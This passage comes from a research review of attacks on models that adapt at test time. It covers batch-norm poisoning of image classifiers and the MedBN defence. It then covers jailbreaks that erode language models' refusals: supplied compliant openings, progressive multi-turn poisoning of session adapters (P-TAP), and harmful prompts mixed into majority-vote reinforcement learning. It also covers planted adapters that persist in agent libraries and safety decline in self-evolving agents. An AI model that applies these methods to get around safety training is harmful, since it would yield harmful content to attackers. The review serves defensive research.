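Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these experiments overstated the danger. They say an outsider can't track weights that change with every batch on the provider's servers, can't normally see other customers' pictures, and may trigger an alarm by sending large numbers of test queries. They also object that Cong and colleagues injected all their poison before adaptation began, which is true of the main experiments but not of those with mixed streams or clean warm-ups.

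Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and initial weights and can see the service's replies to the attacker's own pictures. The attacker submits poisoned pictures while the classifier is adapting to other people's pictures. Su and colleagues modified DIA and TePA, the attack of Cong and colleagues, to fit these conditions and designed two new attacks. One produces uncertain predictions, which cause large updates in methods like TENT. The other produces confident wrong predictions, which can get past filters that reject uncertain pictures.

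The table shows the percentage error rate on other users' CIFAR-10-C pictures for five of the seven adaptation methods tested, with the poison spread evenly through the stream. EATA and SAR skip uncertain pictures when they update. CoTTA and ROID also use a slowly moving average of the model's weights.

| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
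| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

A model that never adapted had an error rate of 43.8 per cent. Under the strongest attack, TENT did much worse than that model, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their advantage over it. The older attacks, DIA and TePA, raised the average error rate across all seven methods from 18.3 per cent to only 20.1 and 21.7 per cent, respectively.

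The criticism holds for the older attacks, but the new ones show that a restricted attacker can still badly damage a simple method. Hiding the live weights also gave little protection. Su and colleagues trained a substitute model to imitate the probabilities the service returned for the attacker's pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over three adaptation methods, attacks prepared on this substitute produced error rates of about 42 per cent, compared with 42 to 45 per cent for attacks prepared on the live model. Returning only the chosen label would make such copying harder.

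Their tests measured only general error. They did not repeat the attack in which Wu and colleagues forced a particular wrong label onto one chosen picture, so it is unclear how often that attack would work for an outsider.

Su and colleagues also added protections one at a time to plain entropy minimisation and measured the error rate under the attack that produces uncertain predictions. Skipping uncertain pictures cut the error rate from 73.9 to 35.9 per cent. Also requiring the model to make consistent predictions on altered copies of each picture cut it to 20.1 per cent, and adding a slowly moving average of the weights cut it to 19.8. The other new attack got past the uncertainty filter more often, giving an error rate of 46.2 per cent, which the full set of protections reduced to 20.2.

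### Replacing the mean with the median

In the five-picture example, the value of 50 moved the mean from 3 to 12 but left the median, the middle value, at 3. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median in batch normalisation. The paper proves that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while attackers who control fewer than half the values can't push the median outside the range of the honest values.

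An attacker can still manipulate the variance, because MedBN averages the squared distances from the median. In the example, the value of 50 raises the standard deviation to 21, so the fourth picture's value shrinks from 0.7 to 0.05, though it stays on the correct side of zero. Park and colleagues also tried a median for this step, which gave a strong defence but substantially lowered accuracy.

The MedBN defence was tested with seven adaptation methods against an attacker who knew everything about the system, including the defence. When the classifier only recomputed its statistics, MedBN cut the success rate of attacks on one chosen picture from 84 to 19 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious pictures in a batch of 200. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious pictures, the success rate fell from 98 to 0.4 per cent. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate slightly on CIFAR-10-C, from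 14.9 to 15.2 per cent, and more on ImageNet-C, from 66.6 to 69.6 per cent.

The protection weakens well before malicious pictures make up half the batch. With 80 malicious pictures out of 200, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C rose to 38 per cent. If all 80 produce extremely high values, the batch median falls at about the 83rd percentile of the honest values, which is within the honest range, as the theorem guarantees, but far from the honest median.

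MedBN also helped less against steady attacks on general accuracy. When attackers poisoned every CIFAR-10-C batch, the error rate was 27 per cent with MedBN and 35 per cent without it, against about 15 per cent with no attack, so more than half the damage remained. Filtering by confidence did little in the MedBN paper's tests, because the malicious pictures often produced confident predictions. Malicious pictures made up 20 per cent of each batch before filtering and at least 15 per cent afterwards.

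### Hidden triggers and damage to future learning

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a more selective attack, which makes the classifier mislabel only pictures containing a trigger while its other predictions look normal. The attacker plants this backdoor entirely during use, without access to the original training. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning to federated systems, in which many devices adapt a common model to their own users. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defensive module that a provider can wrap around existing adaptation methods.

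Poison can also make a model worse at learning something new. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, call such poison a "learning blocker". They study classifiers that learn one new class at a time from labelled pictures, which is ordinary training in stages rather than test-time adaptation. In their simplest attack, the attacker labels pictures of a handwritten 2 as 9, so the network learns the wrong features for a 9 before it is trained on real ones. On handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy on the later class by as much as 62 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the drop reached 40 per cent for one of three learning algorithms.

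Subtler attacks on the learning of future classes had mixed results. Kluss and Bunzel slightly altered the pictures of one class to disrupt learning of the next. One algorithm learned the next class about as well as before, and another learned it better in five of eight cases. Two other attacks reduced accuracy on the new class almost to zero, but they altered that class's own training pictures. The evidence for damage to future learning therefore comes mainly from attacks that replace the labels or pictures of a whole class. A provider could find these attacks by inspecting the data. Kluss and Bunzel did not test them on a small share of the data.

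### Which results apply to language models

DIA has no direct counterpart in most language models because they normalise each token's values separately. One customer's text therefore does not change the statistics used to normalise another's, even if the service processes both in one batch, so these models do not need MedBN. Customers could still affect one another if they shared an adapter or other changed weights.

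The attack by Cong and colleagues on TTT is the closest parallel. They replaced batch normalisation with a version that uses values from one picture at a time, so the poison could reach later pictures only through gradient steps. The training signal also came from the input itself, as it does when a language model predicts the next token. The result shows that damage can accumulate from one user's input to the next through learned weights alone. However, the attack caused a general loss of accuracy rather than a specific false belief or a planted response.

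An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts that follow a gradient closely, but can change text only by choosing among whole tokens. Language-model services also often return text without the full probabilities that Su and colleagues used to build their substitute, which makes a close copy harder to train. Wrong labels are easy to count, but if an attacker wants a language model to answer requests it should refuse, the frozen model may already answer some of them. Researchers need to measure how often it does so before they can attribute the other answers to the writes.

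## Experiments on language models that adapt to a single request

A weight update that lasts for one request can do harm only through the answer to that request. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tests whether chat models' training to refuse harmful requests still works after such an update.

The experiments used 50 harmful requests and seven models whose weights anyone can download, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each request, the model's weights were updated with one, two, five or ten gradient steps, and the model then generated ten replies. Another language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. A request counted towards the attack success rate (ASR@10) if at least one of its ten replies fulfilled it.

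### Who chooses the training text

The experiments cover three settings, which differ in how much of the training text the attacker supplies.

- **Prompt only.** The model trains to predict the text of the request better, then answers that same request. The user adds nothing, as in a service that adapts to whatever people type.
- **Supplied examples.** The user provides five other harmful requests, each paired with the first 10 to 20 tokens of an answer that agrees to help. The pairs contain no complete harmful answers. Some legitimate methods have this form, such as training on a few solved puzzles before attempting a new one.
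- **Target opening.** The user provides an agreeing opening for the request itself, and the model trains to produce it. This is a simple stand-in for methods that reward a model for certain answers while it works on a problem.

The table gives ASR@10 in per cent for updates to a LoRA adapter. Each figure is the model's highest across the four step counts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | No update | Prompt only | Supplied examples | Target opening |
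|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 26 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemma | 7 | 10 | 8 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 2 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 96 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 4 | 8 | 94 | 92 |
| Average | | 4 | 17 | 95 | 93 |

### Adapting on the prompt alone

The rise from 4 to 17 per cent depends partly on choosing the best step count for each model after seeing the results. If every model gets the same number of steps, the average is 13 per cent after one step, 10 after two, 7 after five and 6 after ten. A provider would have to choose the number in advance, so these lower figures are a fairer estimate for this set of requests. More training on the prompt weakened the attack, perhaps because the model began to produce broken text, which the researchers count as safe.

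The two largest models barely changed. The largest model's rise from 4 to 8 per cent amounts to two of the 50 requests. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the training settings for the five smaller models and adjusted them for the two larger ones, so the experiment can't show whether the larger models resisted the attack or the attack was poorly tuned. They also tuned the settings on the target-opening attack, so the results may understate the effect of adapting on the prompt alone.

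Effects were larger on two further sets of requests. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of misuse requests, the average rose from 5 to 23 per cent, again with the best step count for each model. On 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, one step raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 19 to 85 per cent, and five steps brought it down to zero. On the same set, the 70-billion-parameter Llama stayed at 2 per cent, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 10 to 25 per cent, so large models can also be affected.

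### Adapting on text the attacker supplies

The other two settings don't depend on picking the best step count. With five steps for every model, supplied examples still averaged 95 per cent and target openings 89 per cent. But a single step was often too few, and it left the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 at zero with supplied examples.

The weight changes caused most of the attack's success. As a control, the researchers put the same five examples into the conversation as earlier turns, without updating the weights. The average attack success rate (ASR@10) was 10.9 per cent, against 94.9 per cent after five steps of training on the examples. Five of the seven models refused every request in the control.

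Training on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, also made the model comply with requests from other categories, at rates above 85 per cent for almost every pairing. Training on one example instead of five still did substantial damage in most configurations.

Some of the models also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded suspicious. After five steps on supplied examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 0.1 per cent of such requests, down from 12.8. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the update makes the model more compliant in general, but in their figures the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 58 per cent of harmless requests after five steps, up from 30.

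They then repeated the attacks on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, with the settings they had used on their own machines. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, reached 100 per cent with supplied examples and 98 per cent with target openings after ten steps, for less than two dollars. Adapting on the prompt alone had no effect on either model they tried there. Tinker's customers pay to train models on their own data, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chat service can be attacked this way.

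### Broken replies that judges count as harmful

A model that trains several times on one short text can overfit, learning the text itself rather than anything general. Some of the over-trained models kept repeating the agreeing opening, produced strings of one word, or returned a template with the blanks unfilled. These replies were useless for doing harm, but they often began by agreeing to help, and the judge labelled them unsafe despite instructions to treat agreement without harmful content as safe.

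To test the judge, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken replies from their own experiments to 300 replies that people had already labelled. The judge called all 50 broken replies harmful, which lowered its accuracy from 91 per cent on the original set to 78 per cent on the enlarged one. From this fall, they conclude that standard judges overestimate attack success by up to 13 percentage points.

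The 13 points depend on how many replies in this test were broken. A judge that counts every broken reply as harmful overstates the share of harmful replies by the share that are broken. The error would be zero in a run with no broken replies and about 33 points in a run where a third were broken.

The correction requires a reply to pass a validity check before it counts as a successful attack. Rules that look for repetition, echoes of the request and unusually poor vocabulary caught 45 of the 50 broken replies, but missed five that had a step-by-step layout and no content. A language model instructed to judge only whether a reply is a real answer caught all 50. The first version of this judge also rejected some genuine answers that the dataset had cut short; a revised version fixed this and reached 92.3 per cent accuracy. All the attack results above include a validity check, so broken text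 doesn't explain the 95 and 93 per cent results.

The judge still wrongly called 21 of the 300 original replies harmful, and ASR@10 magnifies such mistakes because one flagged reply in ten is enough to count a request as a success. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in a hundred, about 10 per cent of requests would count. The low scores without updates suggest that the judge rarely makes this mistake with plain refusals, but adapted models produce stranger text, which it may misjudge more often. These errors matter most for the prompt-only result, where the effect is small.

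Reported rates of harmful output can also mislead in studies without test-time training. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 73 per cent for a model with no safety training, but much of that output was rambling continuation rather than help. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared a guard model, which flags harmful content or intent, with a judge that checks whether the reply completes the harmful task. On attacks that disguise the request as code or in an encoding, the guard inflated apparent success by 41 to 68 per cent, because it could count a reply that merely repeated the request as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that evaluators can also miss harmful answers written in neutral language. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless their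 judges used the same criterion.

### How much access the attacks assume

A user who can supply training examples, or dictate the opening of the answer that the model trains on, has something close to fine-tuning access. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removes safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises studies in which ten examples were enough. Antonelli and colleagues show that training on only the openings of harmful answers can have the same effect as training on complete ones, and that this takes only a few training steps. A provider could prevent both attacks by not letting users choose the answers that the model trains on.

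The prompt-only result bears more directly on systems that learn from whatever they receive, such as those of Tandon and colleagues or Hu and colleagues. An attacker needs only the chat window, but the measured harm is much smaller and varies widely between models. Antonelli and colleagues describe it as erosion without any harmful data, but the training text was itself a harmful request, so the result doesn't show that adapting to harmless text such as a contract or a recipe would weaken refusals. They also tested fine-tuning of ordinary models, not architectures designed to learn while answering.

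### Why a few steps might undo safety training

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues found that models with and without safety training differ mainly in the first few tokens. If something forces the reply to begin by agreeing, the model tends to carry on and answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes the same weakness.

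Lyu and colleagues attribute this shallowness to training gradients that are larger for the first tokens of a reply than for later ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer a harmful request with "Sorry, I cannot help with that". Before safety training, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has a size of one minus the token's probability, so here it is 0.95. Once "Sorry, I cannot" is in place, even a model without safety training is likely to continue the refusal. If it gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the opening of the reply and has little effect on the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow safety training to gradients concentrated on early tokens.

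The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens become almost certain. When they measured two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which they argue is high for open-ended text. A gradient of 0.5 is smaller than one of 0.95 but far from negligible, so the measurements support a weaker version of the theorem.

This account fits the order of the results. Target openings and supplied examples train the model on the tokens that determine whether it refuses or agrees, and the rest of the answer follows from abilities that safety training left in place. Adapting on the prompt alone never trains the model on an answer, and it has much less effect. The account may also explain an apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues, who found that training on harmful queries about another subject added little. Antonelli and colleagues' examples, which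 transferred well between subjects, included the start of a compliant answer, while Feng and colleagues trained only on queries. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

Refusals also seem to be unusually uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmful instructions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and half its replies began with "I cannot provide information". In training, a fixed refusal behaved much like an arbitrary fixed sentence, which the model learned within about 100 steps. The refusal's gradient was eight times as large as that of a varied reply that addressed the request. Zhang and colleagues argue that behaviour learned this way is easily overwritten.

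Tests of their own remedy give only partial support. They trained one set of models on stock refusals and another on varied, specific ones, then continued training both on harmless data. In the Mistral model, this further training raised the share of harmful replies from 24 to 87 per cent with stock refusals and from 11 to 70 per cent with varied ones. The model trained on varied refusals was safer at the end, but the share rose by about 60 points in both cases.

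A small update could also disable a model's safety behaviour if that behaviour depends on few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews work that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work in which 5 per cent of neurons accounted for over 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such results come from selected models and settings, and that locating some refusal behaviour in a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

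How far into a reply safety training reaches may not be the right measure either. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the model switch to answering, even after many tokens of refusing, so protecting more of the reply would not be enough. Safety training can also change more than the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and the resulting changes spread across the whole assessment.

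*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that updating doesn't by itself erode safety. The models answered each question 64 times and learned over 250 training steps to favour the majority answer. Across five models and three sets of jailbreak prompts, training on mathematics problems alone never raised jailbreak success by more than 2 percentage points. When the researchers mixed harmful prompts into the problems, jailbreak success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, in one case from 41 to 3 per cent. The models mostly refused the harmful prompts, so the majority vote rewarded refusal. Success rose in one combination, from 82 to 94 per cent, where the model already complied with most of the prompts.

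In the same study, mixing in 50 harmless instructions made all three models tested more likely to comply with jailbreaks, perhaps because the training rewarded following instructions in general. Khattar and colleagues scored replies with a guard model, so the size of these increases is uncertain. The decreases in compliance in the other experiments are harder to explain by a judge that overcounts harm. An update can strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on which behaviour the training text and the learning rule reward.

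## Experiments on language models that keep updates across requests

Antonelli and colleagues restored the original weights after every answer, so an attacker had to do all the damage within one request. If a service keeps weight updates for a whole conversation, an early message can change how the model answers a later one. Feng and colleagues tested this in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* with an attack called Progressive Test-Time Adaptation Poisoning, or P-TAP.

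### The same messages with updates on and off

Following Hu and colleagues' perplexity rule, the simulated service trains a session's adapter on each user message but not on the model's replies. The attacker can interact with the service only through chat.

Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench and had another language model write a sequence of twelve messages for each. Every sequence begins with a harmless request, stays on one subject and moves in small steps towards the harmful request, which is the twelfth message. The service trains on the first eleven messages and then answers the twelfth without training on it.

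Gradual approaches of this kind already work on models whose weights never change, because earlier messages influence the model's later replies. To separate this effect from that of the weight updates, the researchers ran each sequence twice, once with updates and once as a control with the adapter held at zero. Both sessions received the same messages under the same settings, so apart from chance, any difference in success comes from turning the updates on. Part of that difference can still arise through the conversation, because the model's replies differ between the two sessions and become part of the context.

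A language model judge scored each final reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, and for ASR@10.

| Model | Greedy, frozen | Greedy, updating | ASR@10, frozen | ASR@10, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
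| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4, about 4 billion | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |
| Average | 34 | 47 | 44 | 66 |

Updating raised the attack success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points with greedy decoding and 22.25 points with ten samples. ASR@10 more than doubled on Llama and Gemma, the two models on which the conversation succeeded least often when they were frozen. On the two Qwen models, the conversation alone succeeded about two times in three, and the updates added 16 to 18 points. The share of individual sampled replies that succeeded rose from 32 to 45 per cent on average, a gain close to the one with greedy decoding. The ten-sample gain is larger because an attack counts as successful if any one of the ten replies succeeds.

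### What the controls rule out

Training on any text might weaken a model's refusals. To test this, Feng and colleagues let the model answer the original messages but trained the adapter on other text. Averaged over the four models, ASR@10 was 66 per cent after training on the attack's own messages and 48 per cent after training on harmful messages about a different subject. It was about 44 per cent after training on harmless text, whether or not the text shared the attack's subject, and the same with no updates. Training therefore raised ASR@10 substantially only when the text was both harmful and on the attack's subject. Individual models departed from this pattern by up to 11 points in either direction (harmless text on the attack's subject took Llama from 20 to 30 per cent), but with 100 behaviours chance could produce differences of that size.

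Rearranging the messages shows how much the gradual escalation matters. The table averages ASR@10 over the four models.

| Messages before the final request | Frozen | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 44 | 66 |
| Shuffled | 27 | 46 |
| Reversed | 18 | 27 |
| The final request itself, eleven times | 12 | 19 |

Shuffling the messages made the attack much weaker in both conditions but narrowed the gap between them only from 22 points to 19. The escalation therefore seems to work mainly through the conversation, while the adapter learns much the same thing in any order. The gap shrank when the most harmful messages came first, perhaps because the conversation then filled with refusals. Repeating the final request tests whether the adapter only needs to become familiar with its wording. The repetition changed ASR@10 by at most 2 points on three models but raised it from 4 to 26 per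 cent on Llama, so familiarity may matter for some models.

On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the researchers also swapped the conversation and the adapter that a session leaves behind. The table shows ASR@10 for the final request under each combination.

| Conversation taken from | Adapter at zero | Adapter from the updating session |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen session | 67 | 71 |
| The updating session | 80 | 85 |
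| No conversation | 5 | 35 |

Updating raised the success rate by 18 points here. The changed conversation alone added 13 points and the changed adapter alone added 4. On this measure, most of the harm had already passed from the weights into the text of the conversation by the last question. If a provider had deleted the adapter just before that question but kept the conversation, the success rate would still have been 80 per cent. With greedy decoding, the adapter had the larger separate effect. It added 7 points alone, the conversation added 1 alone, and the two together added 14. Tests on one model and 100 behaviours can't settle how the effect divides between them.

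The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the poisoned weights have an effect on their own, because the harmful request came with no earlier conversation. ASR@10 was 5 per cent with the original model and 35 per cent with the poisoned adapter. The effect is modest for anyone who gets a single try, since greedy success rose only from 1 to 8 per cent.

The planted change was also narrow. When each poisoned adapter was tested without a conversation on the final requests of the other 99 behaviours, it succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent on its own request and 1 per cent for the original model. By contrast, the examples supplied by Antonelli and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests of nearly every kind. If a P-TAP adapter reached other users, most would notice nothing, and the danger would arise when people asked about the same subject.

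### Other attacks gained nothing from the updates

Feng and colleagues repeated the matched comparison with two published multi-turn jailbreaks whose early messages contain no openly harmful text. One uses analogies with harmless subjects and holds back the harmful content until its last message. Turning updates on changed its ASR@10 by between −16 and +4 points, depending on the model. The other approaches its target through innocent-looking questions about a related person or organisation, and updates changed no measure on any model by more than 2.5 points. The researchers attribute the analogy result to the adapter learning a harmless instruction that the messages kept repeating. Shorter training may also be part of the reason, because both sequences had only five messages and the adapter took four steps instead of eleven.

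These comparisons make the headline figures less alarming. The analogy attack reached 64 per cent against the frozen Gemma model, while P-TAP reached 43 per cent with updates on. An attacker who could choose the better of those two attacks for each model would average about 62 per cent against frozen models and 67 per cent against updating ones, which cuts the attacker's advantage from updating from 22 points to 5. The advantage remains large on the two Qwen models and nearly disappears on Llama, and on Gemma the attacker does worse with updates on. P-TAP shows that messages can poison an adapter, but it is weaker evidence that updates make a service much easier to jailbreak for someone who already knows the alternatives.

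An attacker might also do better than these figures by rewriting the messages in response to the model's replies. The escalating method on which P-TAP builds normally does this, but Feng and colleagues left that step out so that both sessions would receive the same text. However, the messages grow openly harmful, and a filter on incoming text flagged all 100 sequences before the final turn.

The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and the experiments simulated the service with one update rule. The judge scored refusals and irrelevant replies lowest, which should exclude most of the broken text that misled judges in the single-request experiments. Comparing matched sessions would mostly cancel a constant bias in the judge, but not a bias towards the odd text that adapted models sometimes write.

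### Learning from a majority vote

P-TAP exploits a rule that teaches the model to predict the user's text. Test-time reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own replies, so a user affects it by choosing the questions. The model writes 64 replies to each question, and the training program labels each reply with its last word or number. Replies with the most common label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and updates then make the rewarded replies more likely. Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreak prompts into a stream of competition mathematics problems, six prompts for every ten problems.

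If the model refuses a harmful request in 40 of its 64 replies, or 62.5 per cent, and every refusal ends in the same word, the refusals win the vote. In a simplified model where a single score z sets the probability of refusal, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the expected reward is p and its gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, three updates raise the refusal rate from 62.5 to 67.8, 72.4 and then 76.2 per cent. If 40 replies complied and all ended in the same word, three updates would instead reduce refusals from 37.5 to 23.8 per cent, because the procedure rewards the majority answer without checking whether it is right.

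In real replies, refusals tend to end alike, while compliant answers end in many different ways, and this favours refusal. If 24 replies refuse with the same last word and 40 comply with 40 different last words, refusal wins by 24 votes to 1. Khattar and colleagues give this as the reason safe behaviour grew much more strongly than harmful behaviour in their tests. It would explain why the smallest Qwen model complied with 74 per cent of one set of jailbreaks before training and with none afterwards, which a plain majority can't explain. The method therefore strengthens whichever behaviour produces the most uniform endings, which isn't always what the model already tends to do.

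Mixing jailbreak prompts into the training stream made the models safer but less accurate at mathematics than training on mathematics alone. After training on mathematics alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy on the problems from 24.0 to 37.7 per cent. With jailbreak prompts in the stream it reached between 32.3 and 36.0, even though the researchers ran more steps so that it would see as many mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 22.0 to 31.5 per cent on the clean stream but ended between 18.1 and 21.7 on the mixed ones, below its starting accuracy. Accuracy was lower than after clean training in all 15 combinations of model and prompt set. In the training logs, the models had begun to reuse stock phrases on unrelated problems, and one often answered 0 whatever the question, which may explain the lower accuracy. An attacker who wanted only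 to degrade such a service could do so with prompts that the model refuses.

Harmless instructions, which had made models more compliant, raised jailbreak success by between 2 and 16 points across the five models.

Attackers can also combine a harmful request and a mathematics problem in one prompt, as Khattar and colleagues did. The vote depends on the numerical answer at the end of the reply, so the reward for the mathematics also reinforces the compliance that came before it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of jailbreaks from a collection not used in training rose from about 1 to 45 per cent, and accuracy on the mathematics fell to 3.3 per cent. The attack was unreliable, however. When the researchers built the combined prompts from another collection, the rise on the same model disappeared after about 100 steps, and one Qwen model became no more harmful. Withholding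 the reward unless the winning label was a number neutralised plain jailbreak prompts on the smallest Qwen model, but had no effect on the combined prompts, because their replies end in a number.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that the learning rule also matters in ordinary training on new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning steadily eroded safety-related behaviour, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left it comparatively stable. Results from P-TAP therefore may not apply to services that use a different learning rule.

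### Agents that train while they work

An agent working through a long task produces text that a service can train on. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each task a private adapter, updated it every five steps, and reset it to its starting state when the task ended. They tried training on the agent's messages, the environment's responses, and short summaries of progress.

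Wang and colleagues' main finding is a failure that can occur without an attacker. When an agent gets stuck, it repeats itself, the service trains on the repetition, and the updated agent becomes more likely to repeat itself. In failed tasks, the adapted model drifted far from the base model, with a KL divergence above 2.0 (identical predictions give 0). To break the loop, they reduced the weight of any token inside a three-token phrase that earlier updates had used. A phrase seen four times before counts for a fifth of its normal weight, and no token falls below a twentieth. With this rule, the divergence stayed under 0.5, success on household tasks in a text-based simulator rose by up to 5.0 points, and the share of software bugs fixed rose by up to 4.9 points.

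The agent succeeded on 54.3 per cent of household tasks when the service trained on the summaries, 49.3 per cent when the summaries were put into the prompt instead, and 50.7 per cent with neither method. Designers therefore have some reason to prefer weight updates, although the gains are small.

These experiments measured task success, not resistance to attack, but an attacker could influence the training text. The environment's output can include web pages, files and error messages written by strangers, and a user can steer the agent's own messages. The repetition rule would weaken an attack that sends the same sentence many times, but text with new wording keeps its full weight.

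### Adapters that outlast the task

*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) goes further by keeping the adapters. Its model decides whether to answer a question directly, train a new adapter, or load one it trained earlier. It can choose among five training methods, including the perplexity rule behind P-TAP and the majority vote. The system stores each finished adapter in a library with a short text description, which the model later uses to judge whether the adapter suits a new question. On a stream of 176 test questions, chosen so that most would benefit from training, accuracy rose from 25.6 to 51.0 per cent. Over three runs, the system corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. The model loaded an old adapter on 100 questions, which helped on 61 and hurt on one.

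The library matters more to an attacker than the score, because a poisoned adapter stored there would return whenever its description matched a later question, while the poison in a P-TAP session disappears with the conversation. The narrow effect of P-TAP would also be less of an obstacle here, because the system would load the adapter for questions close to the subject on which the attacker had trained it. The majority-vote method pools several questions before training, so one person's question could shape an adapter built mostly from other people's. These risks are inferred from the design, not measured in an attack. The reward that trained the model's choices covers correct answers, computation used and invalid actions, but not safety.

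Systems that learn one person's preferences keep updates even longer. *WASP* (2026) stores each user's preferences in an adapter on top of a frozen shared model and updates it as the history grows. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from a simulated user's responses to its answers over 1,500 consecutive interactions. Three compatible preferences arrived in sequence, each for 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. A planted preference might also last through a thousand further interactions, unless later feedback contradicts it.

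Lasting updates can also make a model harder to attack. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, trained one adapter continuously on live conversations in which another model, playing a hostile user, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 break its operator's rules. The hostile user adapted its tactics as training went on. The untrained model kept to the rules in 27.2 per cent of conversations, and the best training method raised this to 75.2 per cent. Putting examples of earlier conversations in the model's prompt gave 24.1 per cent. Some of the improvement was on scenarios the model had already trained on, and the average on new scenarios was 61.2 per cent. Rewards came from an automatic checker that the user could not influence.

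Without such a check, self-training can erode safety even when nobody attacks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that a corrupted update can spoil the signal that selects later training data, which lets in more corruption. In their own test, all 40 attacks on one agent framework left lasting effects, but the test concerned the software around a model, so it is weak evidence about weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured weight changes directly. Every model they tested scored lower on safety tests after training on tasks that the models had made up for themselves. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, though one of the two was a base model that had never had a chat assistant's safety training and so had less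 safe behavior to lose. After a separate computer-use agent trained on its own recent failures, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

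## Experiments on recurrent and surprise-driven memory

The attacks on language models described so far changed adapters or ordinary weights, which a service trained with an optimiser. In the memory that Behrouz and colleagues designed, the model itself writes to the memory at every token, and it writes more strongly when the memory predicted badly. This suggests that anyone who can write text that the memory predicts badly can steer what it stores. Testing this claim means asking whether an attacker can force a write, whether that write can displace what the user supplied earlier, and whether the result lasts long enough to matter.

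No published experiment seems to have tested the claim directly, either on a Titans-type memory or on layers that train on their context, like those of Tandon and colleagues, although a little-noticed one may exist. This may be because researchers must build and train such a memory before they can attack it. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results hard to reproduce. Evidence on the three questions therefore comes from related systems, and applying it to Titans is inference.

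### Forcing a write

For services that update once per query, Feng and colleagues set the surprise threshold to 3. At most 2.0 per cent of the attack messages on each of the four models fell below it, and the service trained on the rest. This helps explain why the higher threshold barely weakened the attack.

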